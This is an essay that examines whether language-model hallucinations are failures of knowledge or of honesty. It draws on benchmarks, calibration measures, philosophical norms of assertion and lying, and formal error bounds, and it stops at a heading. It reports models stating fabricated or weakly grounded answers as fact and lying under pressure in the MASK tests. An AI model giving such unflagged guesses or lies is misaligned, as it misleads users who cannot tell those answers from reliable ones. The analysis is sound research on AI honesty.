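# Whether hallucination in language models is a failure of capability or of honesty

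## What hallucination is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they sometimes write fluent, specific and plausible statements that are false. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, although they have little in common with the human experience of seeing or hearing things that are not there.

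In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and month if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The wording of the request allowed a reply such as "I don't know", but the model never gave one. It may have had no information about the date and no means of telling a real birthday from an invented one, which would be a failure of capability. Or it may have had some internal signal that the grounds for any date were weak, but gave the dates without saying so, which looks more like a failure of honesty. The three dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

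### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, each token being a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model is asked for a person's birthday and spreads the probability thinly over many dates, it can easily give three different answers when asked three times.

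The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of documents. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that these documents carry no labels marking statements as true or false, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce some errors even if every document were accurate. In the later stage, post-training, developers train the model on sample conversations, human ratings and automatically graded tasks so that it answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes declines to answer.

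A model's parametric knowledge is the information stored in its weights. A chatbot with a search engine can look up a birthday, but without one it can use only its parametric knowledge and the text of the conversation.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers record the activations for many true and false statements and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers. To test whether it does, researchers use steering. They change the activations while the model runs, for instance by shifting them in the direction that separates true from false statements, and observe whether the output changes. A talk entitled *Cognitive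 Dissonance* describes two ways to assess what a model believes: probing its activations and asking it.

### Which errors count

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different kinds of error. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) sorts them into factual errors, failures of faithfulness and logical fallacies. A model that gets a birthday wrong makes a false statement about the world. A model that changes the date when summarising a contract contradicts a text it was given, and one that draws an invalid conclusion from correct premises reasons badly. Some errors are hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They class this as a contradiction of the prompt, which contained the word, but it could equally be called a failure to count.

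The dispute about capability and honesty is mostly about false statements about the world that a model makes from parametric knowledge. Missing information might well explain a wrong birthday, but it cannot explain a misquoted date from a contract the model was given. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) limits its argument to the same kind of false statement and concentrates on obscure facts, such as which US television station first aired a Canadian reality series.

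Even for factual errors, hallucination has two competing definitions. The broad definition covers any plausible falsehood. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, counts any output that appears credible but is factually wrong or unfaithful to the supplied context, regardless of how confident it sounds. The narrow definition covers only confident errors. Yona and colleagues use this one, and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the user can check. OpenAI's article uses both definitions within a few lines, first describing a model that "confidently generates an answer that isn't true" and then defining hallucinations as plausible but false statements.

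*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and 4 reported having done so.

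Whether hallucination looks like a failure of capability or of honesty depends partly on how it is defined. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 had written "possibly 15 June, but I am not sure". Under the broad definition, this would still be a hallucination, and the model could have avoided it only by knowing the date or not giving one. Hallucination then looks like a lack of knowledge. Under the narrow definition, the hedge would have removed the hallucination without adding any knowledge, so the fault must have been in how the model presented its answer. The narrow definition therefore favours the view that hallucination is a failure of honesty.

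The narrow definition of hallucination as confident error is ambiguous, because "confident" can describe either the wording of a response or the model's internal state. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. By that test, a bare "15-06" is confident, even though the prompt asked only for a date. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can also be wrong when it is internally confident. They call these errors "honest mistakes" but still count them as hallucinations. The narrow definition therefore covers both the unflagged guess, an answer stated flatly on weak grounds, and the sincere error, and only the unflagged guess is plausibly dishonest.

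An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the classification depends on the test. They put factual questions to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and repeated each question with different paraphrases, instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions that the models got wrong at first, they got 36% wrong in every version without ever expressing doubt. When the researchers added one instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent errors without any expressed doubt fell to 4%, while the share with some expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. In most of the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer to at least one version of the question.

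So these models could be made to express doubt about most of their persistent errors. The scoring is generous, though, because a single hedge in any version of a question moves it into the "uncertain" group, even if the model gave a confident false answer to the original.

### What a hallucination rate measures

Most tests of factual knowledge sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions (refusals to answer or replies of "I don't know"). OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models this way on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below give the published figures, and the other two are calculated from them by division.

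| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of the answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of the questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

Judging by their right answers, the two models know about the same amount. When o4-mini did not answer correctly, it almost always gave a wrong answer, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained in two out of three such cases. Any of the last four rows except abstentions could be called a "hallucination rate", so the rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini could be 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the row.

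The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the measure in the last row. It contains 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools and with instructions to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. A separate net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

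Results for current models also show that a model can know more than another and still give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, includes an instruction to abstain when in doubt. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first for accuracy, with 68% of the questions right. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%, measured as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

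A model can lower its hallucination rate by getting better at spotting its own errors, or by abstaining more often overall, which withholds right answers along with wrong ones. A low rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model is honest. Yona and colleagues complain that reported reductions in hallucination often come from abstaining more.

Figures from a developer's own tests need even more caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figure fell to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the following day. OpenAI attributed changes of this kind to noise and to differences in the model's exact version and set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the technical documentation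 did not give the number of test items.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model could have flagged its errors only if its confidence was lower when it was wrong. Researchers measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by reading the probabilities it gives to its tokens, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree. Measured the last way, DeepSeek-V3 had little confidence in any birthday it gave, although each answer looked certain on its own.

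Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Discrimination is the ability to separate individual right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use a simple case to show that a model can have the first without the second. If a model reports 60% confidence in each of a hundred answers and sixty are right, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help identify the forty wrong answers, because every answer has the same score.

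The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence 90%, 80% and 50%, and two wrong ones with 60% and 30%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the exception being 50% against 60%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1.0. The model that always reports 60% produces only ties and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

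In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Several of these studies tested older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so the range may not hold for current ones. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them, and this share would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Such a model has enough information about its own reliability to justify hedging, but too little to identify which answers are false.

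### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems, and a related call for research proposals by Owain Evans distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful to the degree that it avoids saying what is false, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead says the Earth is round to do well on a science quiz, it is truthful on this point but dishonest.

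*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. It uses one prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to elicit a statement under pressure to lie. Accuracy compares the belief with the facts, and honesty compares the statement with the belief. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. The prompts were designed to draw out lies, so the result does not carry over directly to a plain question about a birthday, but it does show that accuracy can improve without honesty improving.

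Honesty is the harder of the two to check because doing so requires knowing what a model believes. Evans notes that it may be unclear what it means for a language model to believe anything. GPT-3, an early model, might correctly predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson would answer "no", but this would not show that the model itself "knows" the answer is yes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also uses belief to distinguish dishonesty from incompetence. It defines dishonesty as stating something that the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. The document treats honesty as operationally undefined when researchers cannot find out what, if anything, a model assesses as true.

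The three birthdays do not fit neatly into either half of that scheme. A model that gives a new date on each attempt probably does not believe any of them, and there is no sign that it believed 15 June was false when it wrote it. MASK records the absence of a consistent belief separately and does not count it as a lie. By Evans's definition, however, an honest system asserts only what it believes, so giving a date the model did not believe breaks that rule if it counts as an assertion.

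## What honesty asks of a speaker

Evans's rule that an honest system asserts only what it believes is one answer to an older philosophical question about what condition a speaker must meet to assert something properly. To assert is to make a claim about how things are, as when one person tells another "John is in his office", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. Philosophers call a rule that sets this condition a norm of assertion. The best-known candidates require knowledge, truth, reasonable belief or simply belief. Philosophers proposed these norms for human speakers, and they disagree about whether a language model can assert anything at all, but the norms help to distinguish several faults that a false answer can have.

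### The knowledge norm

Timothy Williamson proposed the norm of assertion that philosophers have discussed most. As Garcia Carpintero words it, one must assert p only if one knows p, where p is any statement. The rule is strict, because on most accounts knowing something requires at least that it is true and that one believes it on good grounds. But other obligations can outweigh the rule. In Williamson's example, someone breaks it with good reason by shouting "That is your train!" without knowing that it is, because the other person may be about to miss it.

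*Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) examines Williamson's arguments for the rule that speakers should assert only what they know. One of them draws on ordinary conversation, where people often respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know?" A speaker who can only reply "I don't" is under pressure to take the assertion back.

Another argument for the knowledge norm comes from lotteries. In *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, Hinchman (2013) gives the case of Susan, who tells Andrew that his ticket has lost when her only evidence is its low chance of winning. Suppose one ticket in a million wins, and the draw has taken place but neither of them has seen the result. Susan's statement is 99.9999% likely to be true, yet it still seems wrong for her to make it. But she could properly tell Andrew last night's football score after reading it in a newspaper, even if the newspaper misprints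 one score in ten thousand, so that she is 99.99% likely to be right. A norm that only set a minimum probability could not account for both judgments, because any threshold low enough to permit the football score would also permit the statement about the ticket. The knowledge norm accounts for both if people can get knowledge from a newspaper but not from odds alone.

The remaining argument uses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in the 1940s. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" contains no contradiction and could be true of someone, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The same goes for "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts something implies, without asserting it, that they know it. The speaker then denies in the second half of the sentence what they implied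 in the first.

The absurdity comes from asserting the words, not from the words themselves. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models judge such sentences, describes a pupil called Robin who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. This isn't odd, because someone reading aloud does not vouch for what is on the page.

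Reasonable mistakes pose a problem for the knowledge norm. Suppose a woman tells a friend which model of watch she owns, and she has good evidence, but the shop mislabeled it. What she said is false, so she did not know it and has broken the norm, although it is hard to see what she should have done differently. Williamson accepts that a speaker can have excellent evidence for an assertion that still lacks warrant. His defenders can add that she has an excuse, just as a driver with a faulty speedometer may have an excuse for speeding.

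Experiments have not settled whether ordinary speakers think an assertion must be true to be acceptable. In some experiments, participants judged that people should not make reasonable but false assertions. But in four further experiments that Markus Kneer published in 2018, participants accepted false assertions as long as the speaker justifiably believed them.

If the knowledge norm is right, every hallucination that counts as an assertion breaks it, because nobody can know a falsehood. But the woman with the watch breaks it too, and nobody would call her dishonest, so a speaker can be at fault under the norm without being dishonest.

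### The truth norm

Weiner (2005) argues in *Must we know what we say?* that proper assertions need only be true. He thinks this rule, together with conversational norms that govern all speech acts, explains the evidence better than the knowledge norm does.

Predictions are among his best cases. A naval captain with long experience of fighting the French watches an enemy ship and says that the French will wait until nightfall to attack. He has no proof, and arguably doesn't know that they will. But if the French do attack at nightfall, it would be strange to complain that he should not have said so.

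Lotteries look like a problem for the truth norm. Susan seems at fault for telling Andrew he had lost, yet she had every reason to think she was complying with the norm, and almost certainly was. Weiner can reply that her fault was conversational. Andrew already knew the odds, so there was little point in telling him he had lost unless she had fresh news. He would naturally infer that she had seen the result, so her statement misled him about her grounds even though it was true.

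Lucky guesses are a harder case for the truth norm. If a speaker picks a birthday at random and happens to be right, the assertion satisfies the norm, even though the speaker had no reason to expect it to. A defender of the norm has to say that the answer was fine but the speaker was careless about whether it was true. This makes the truth norm close to what Evans calls truthfulness. It is a poor test of honesty, because a speaker can fail it while being sincere or pass it with a careless guess.

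### Belief and reasonable belief

Under the belief norm, or rule of sincerity, speakers should assert only what they believe. This norm directly explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. It also fits the common view that someone who passes on an error in good faith has been honest.

But the belief norm doesn't require speakers to have grounds for what they believe. Someone convinced by a dream that a bridge is unsafe can state this as fact without breaking the norm. The norm also doesn't explain what is wrong with saying "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", since a speaker could believe both parts of the sentence.

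Another difficulty is how sure a person must be to believe something. Some philosophers hold that belief is weak, meaning that a person can believe the most likely of several possibilities while giving it a fairly low probability. Someone who thinks one horse has a 40% chance of winning, and no other has more than 15%, may well say "I think it'll be that one". If that much confidence is enough for belief, the belief norm permits a lot of guessing.

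Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, makes a different argument against the knowledge norm, using cases that count equally against the belief norm. The best known concerns Stella, a devoutly Christian teacher of nine- and ten-year-olds. Stella is a creationist and so believes that the theory of evolution is false, though she admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her belief rests on faith alone. She thinks a teacher ought to present what the evidence supports, so she prepares her lesson from reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, and so on most accounts she does not know it. Lackey argues that her assertion still deserves no criticism.

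Lackey calls such statements selfless assertions. In another of her cases, a doctor knows that research has found no link between vaccines and autism. After his own daughter is diagnosed with autism, he can't stop believing that a vaccine caused it. He recognises that his doubts come from grief, and he tells a patient's parents that there is no link.

Lackey proposes that a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it, and at least partly for that reason. This rule replaces the requirement that the speaker know or believe what they assert. Stella, the doctor and the woman with the mislabelled watch all meet it. The man who dreamed about the bridge does not, however sincere he is.

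Philosophers who prefer the knowledge norm have several replies. They can treat Stella like the person shouting about the train, and hold that her duty to her pupils outweighs the norm without making it false. Some relax the norm so that a speaker need only be in a position to know, as Stella is, since only her faith keeps her from knowing. Others separate private belief from the commitments that come with a role, and argue that Stella is committed to evolution as a teacher even though she does not believe in it.

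Moore's sentences cause more trouble for the reasonable-belief norm. McGlynn (2008) notes that, in Lackey's own cases, it is reasonable for the speaker to believe a statement and also reasonable for them to believe that they don't know it. So when Stella says "Modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't know that they did," each half seems to meet the norm, yet the whole sounds absurd. Zheng and colleagues apply the norm to a similar sentence, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Inspection results might give a visitor grounds for the first half, and noticing her own fear of the glass might give her grounds for the second. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the norm can permit her assertion, but that this leaves open whether her state of mind is rational.

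A supporter of Lackey's norm can accept this result for the visitor and call the sentence odd but proper, or add a general rule against misleading hearers, much as Weiner does. Either way, the cases weaken the idea that honesty is just a match between words and belief, since Stella would have taught her class creationism if she had followed her belief.

### When a false answer is a lie

According to the standard philosophical definition in *Lying and Deception*, a speaker lies by saying something they believe is false in order to deceive someone. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is false.

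An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. This definition has strange results. A man who knows that his rival distrusts him might say what he believes is true, expecting the rival to conclude the opposite. If his belief is wrong, he has lied under this definition, even though he said what he believed. And someone who tries to deceive by giving a birthday they think is wrong has not lied if the date turns out to be right. Some philosophers accept this second result and keep falsity as a condition of lying, while others consider the statement a lie that happened to be true.

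The main dispute is whether lying requires intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomas Carson, Don Fallis and James Mahon among those involved. Mahon, who wrote the entry, calls definitions that require this intent "deceptionist" and the others "non-deceptionist".

Carson's best-known argument against the requirement that a liar intend to deceive concerns a student who cheated on an exam. The dean knows he cheated, and the student knows the dean knows. But the dean only punishes students who confess, so the student says "I did not cheat." He has no hope of deceiving anyone. It still seems natural to call his statement a lie, which Carson explains by saying that the student vouched for something he knew to be false.

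Fallis, in *What is Lying*, instead defines lying by the rules of conversation. On his account, a person lies by stating something they believe to be false while believing that a rule against doing so is in force. The student in the dean's office is lying because they believe the rule applies there, while an actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark is not lying, since he doesn't believe it applies to a performance.

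Not everyone accepts that these cases refute the older view. *Lying and Deception: A Happy Marriage* challenges much of the evidence that the speakers in them have no intent to deceive. The student, for instance, may want the official record to include a denial that could mislead someone later. The paper also argues that philosophers who drop intent to deceive as a condition of lying cannot explain some of the moral features of lying.

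This dispute has limited bearing on hallucination because both the standard definition and Fallis's require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. A model that gives a wrong birthday without treating the date as false has not lied under either definition, whether or not it intended to deceive.

### Asserting without belief or disbelief

Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, gives two main reasons why people assert falsehoods: they are mistaken, or they deliberately say what they know to be false. Neither applies to someone who is asked for a person's birthday and makes up an answer, such as 15 June. The speaker has no view about whether that date is right, and gives it because they were asked for one.

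The fabricator has not lied under the standard definition, because a liar needs an opinion about what is true in order to avoid saying it. Kotzee attributes this point to Harry Frankfurt, who called talk that shows no concern for truth "bullshit". The fabricator has still done something wrong under three of the four norms, because they do not know that the date is right, do not believe it, and could not reasonably believe it. The answer would satisfy the fourth norm, truth, only if the date happened to be right.

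Paul Grice makes the same distinction in his rules for cooperative conversation. One rule is not to say what you believe to be false, and another is not to say things for which you lack adequate evidence. A liar breaks the first rule, while a person who fabricates a date breaks only the second.

The fault also involves something close to deception. On a weaker version of the knowledge account, which *Assertion and Its Many Norms* traces to Peter Unger and other philosophers, asserting something means representing oneself as knowing it. A hearer who is simply told "15 June" will suppose that the speaker has some source for the date, and will be wrong about the speaker as well as the birthday. Unflagged guesses mislead in the same way but less, because the speaker has some grounds and lets the hearer think they are stronger.

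Kotzee's account of why lying is wrong also applies to making up answers. Lies can succeed only because most people speak honestly most of the time, and if everyone lied there would be little point in listening. There would be just as little point if people routinely made up answers when they had none, even if they never said anything they believed to be false.

Carson's definition of lying is broader than the standard one on this point. It covers statements the speaker believes to be false or probably false, and he allows an alternative version in which the speaker need not believe either, as long as they don't believe the statement is true. Under that version, a person who invents a wrong date and gives their word for it is lying. So fabrication falls short of lying under the standard definition, but not under every definition that philosophers defend.

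### What a hearer relies on

The norms so far concern the speaker. A hearer has a more practical problem, which is whether to believe what they have just heard.

In Lackey's example, Stella's pupils seem to learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it herself. The statement is true, it comes from good sources, and Stella would have told them something else if the evidence had pointed elsewhere. Lackey concludes that hearers can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it. Their knowledge depends on testimonial reliability, meaning how well the speaker's statements track the truth, and sincerity is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

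Lackey imagines a speaker, Bertha, whose errors of perception cancel out her lies. When Bertha sees a deer, she mistakes it for a horse, then says it is a deer because she means to deceive. Her reports are reliable even though she is insincere. It is much more common for a speaker to be honest but wrong, as when someone sincerely repeats a misprint.

The example of Stella shows that one speaker in a chain of testimony can lack belief, but not that all of them can. Her reliability depends on the books she consulted, and the people who wrote them presumably believed and knew what they wrote.

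Richard Moran defends a different account, the assurance view. He argues that an approach like Lackey's treats a person's words too much like footprints or photographs, as evidence from which a hearer can infer something. Unlike a photograph, a speaker who tells someone something also takes responsibility for its truth. The speaker invites the hearer to believe *him or her*, and the hearer has a complaint against the speaker if the statement turns out to be false or groundless.

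This view explains well what is wrong with the fabricated birthday. A speaker who answers without hedging gives an assurance with nothing to back it, and lets down a hearer who relies on it even if the date happens to be right. The view's implications for Stella are less clear. She might be vouching for the lesson as a teacher, in which case the pupils can rely on her word whatever she privately believes. But if an assurance is supposed to express the speaker's own conviction, the pupils have received a weaker assurance than they think, although what they learnt is true.

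Lackey objects that an assurance does not make a statement more likely to be true. A sincere and responsible speaker may vouch for a belief that comes from wishful thinking, which gives the hearer somebody to blame but no good reason to believe it. An eavesdropper also seems to have as much evidence as the addressee, despite receiving no assurance. These are strong objections to an account of what makes testimony a source of knowledge, but they do not undermine Moran's explanation of why the addressee, unlike the eavesdropper, has a right to complain.

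On both accounts, hearers must judge how far to trust a speaker. They appear to do this badly with chatbots. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists at the university found that users rated a fluent chatbot that hallucinated just as highly as a curt one that made no mistakes.

The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so their equal ratings do not show that users missed the errors. Users may have marked the fluent chatbot down for its mistakes and up by about the same amount for its manner. Even so, its fluency made up for its errors, and a language model can write fluently whether or not it has any information.

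Two other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. McVerry reports one of them in the Penn State article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Giving people a way to verify the information helped make them more sceptical.

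In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers that came with various indicators of reliability, such as confidence labels and lists of sources. Before they learnt which answers were right, they gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, a standardised difference of 0.16. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once they learnt which answers were correct, however, correctness had the largest effect on their ratings, so they evidently cared about accuracy.

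These results make it more important for a speaker to be honest about its grounds for an answer. An unflagged guess does more harm when hearers cannot easily tell that it is unreliable, because a hedge may be the only warning they get.

### Five answers to one question

Suppose somebody was born on 9 October, and five people are each asked for the date. All five name 4 March.

- Ada knows that the birthday is 9 October and wants to mislead the person asking.
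- Ben read 4 March in a normally accurate reference book, which contains a misprint.
- Carla has no idea and makes the date up.
- Dev half remembers the date, is 30% sure of it and says "4 March".
- Elif is also 30% sure, and says "Possibly 4 March, but I'm only about 30% sure."

The table applies the standard definition of lying and assumes that to believe something is to be more sure of it than not.

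| Speaker | Does the speaker lie? | Norms broken | What a hearer may rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, who knows the real date | Yes | Knowledge, truth, reasonable belief, belief | Nothing; Ada has given a false assurance |
| Ben, who is sincerely mistaken | No | Knowledge, truth | Ben's sincerity and his usually good source, though the date is wrong |
| Carla, who invents a date | No, unless she believes the date is false | Knowledge, truth, reasonable belief, belief | Nothing; an invented date is right about once in 365 times |
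| Dev, who is 30% sure and answers flatly | No | Knowledge, truth, reasonable belief, belief | A 30% chance that the date is right, which the hearer has no way of knowing |
| Elif, who is 30% sure and says so | No | None | A possible date to check, with a stated 30% chance of being right |

Elif breaks no norm because she asserts only that the birthday might be 4 March and that she is about 30% sure, and she knows both. Her answer would still be a hallucination on the broad definition, though not on the narrow one.

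A test that scored only the date would give all five speakers the same mark. It would also miss the difference between Dev and Elif over more questions. If both are well calibrated, each will name the right date in about three out of ten such cases, so their dates are equally reliable, but only Elif's listeners can tell these answers from the ones the speaker is sure of.

Whether Carla lied or only fabricated depends partly on whether she thinks about the odds. If she does, she will realise that a date picked at random has about a 99.7% chance of being wrong. Like Susan with the lottery ticket, she then has excellent odds and no other evidence. If such odds are enough for belief, Carla believes her answer is false, and she has lied if she also means to deceive. If they are not enough, or if she never thinks about them, she has no belief about whether her answer is true and has only fabricated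 it.

Dev's case is even more sensitive to definitions. On the view that belief is weak, he may count as believing that the birthday is 4 March, because he thinks that date is likelier than any other. He then satisfies the belief norm and is sincere. But on Carson's broader definition of lying, he lies, because he gives his word for something he thinks has a 70% chance of being false. The result depends less on definitions under the knowledge and reasonable-belief norms. Dev breaks both, because he does not know the date and his faint memory does not make it reasonable to believe it outright. His fault is that he presents weak grounds as good ones.

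The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were fabrications like Carla's if the model had no information favouring any of the dates, and closer to Dev's unflagged guess if it had a little.

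## The view that models hallucinate because they do not know

On the capability view, most hallucinations are honest mistakes. A model produces wrong dates by the same process that produces right ones, and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

Two main arguments support this view. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining pushes models towards false statements about certain facts, even if the training text contains no errors. Yona and colleagues argue that later training cannot remove these errors without also removing some correct answers, because a model's confidence only roughly indicates which of its answers are wrong.

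### Writing and judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, start with a task that looks easier than writing. A program receives plausible statements one at a time and labels each as valid or as an error. Half come from the source of the training text, which their proof assumes contains no errors, and the other half are random false statements.

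Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that labels badly by this rule must also write falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × mislabelling rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
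- The mislabelling rate is the share of statements in the half-and-half test that the rule gets wrong.
- V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) is a gap between two shares: the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold, and the share of the training source that does.

The proof deals separately with false statements that the rule accepts and true ones that it rejects. The model writes each false statement that the rule accepts with a probability above 1/E, but that statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the mislabelling rate.

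Suppose the rule rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training source. If δ is near zero, about 30% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are few true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/E. So nearly 30% of what the model writes is false.

The bound can be tight. For example, a model with no information about anyone's birthday spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each person. Every statement then falls below the threshold, so the rule rejects them all and mislabels the true half of the test, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

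The link to labelling is useful because researchers already understand why programs mislabel things. Sometimes they do so because they are unsuited to the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it cannot distinguish whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half of these sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model will complete at least half of the full set incorrectly. Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is hard for a similar reason, since the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

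Another reason birthdays are difficult is that they follow no pattern a model could learn. Training on a million people's birthdays does not help it predict anyone else's.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues model facts such as birthdays by assuming that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. A model can memorise any answer that appears in its training text. If an answer never appears, nothing the model has learned helps it find that answer. The proof therefore treats the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. No model could label those dates as correct or incorrect better than chance, so the error rate depends on how often questions about missing facts come up.

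Nobody can count the facts missing from a training set, but a method that Alan Turing devised gives an estimate. The last example to arrive was new only if it occurs once in the whole set. Any example is equally likely to have arrived last, so the share of examples that occur once is the chance that the last arrival was new. This is roughly the chance that the next one will be new.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, of which 20 million are the only mention of that person's birthday and the rest repeat the birthdays of better-known people. Because a fifth of the statements are single mentions, about a fifth of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the set. A model that imitates the source has to invent dates for these people and will almost always get them wrong, so its error rate will be about 20%.

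The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of single mentions and N is the number of training examples. In the example, the first two corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of 18% if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that would have an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is close to the best that a model of this kind can do. But with only 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size would be about 90 points and the bound would be useless.

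Single mentions serve only to estimate how much is missing from the data. The errors do not fall on the people mentioned once, and a model could memorise all 20 million of their birthdays and still have the same error rate. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the 80 million repeated statements concern a million celebrities, 95% of the people in the set appear only once, but the predicted error rate is still 20% because celebrities come up far more often.

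The rule fits some familiar cases, such as country capitals, which appear many times in training text and which models rarely get wrong. It fits book and article references less well. Publications usually appear in several places, so the rule predicts few errors, but models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. These extra errors don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but they mean that gaps in the training text don't fully explain hallucination.

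### What the proof assumes

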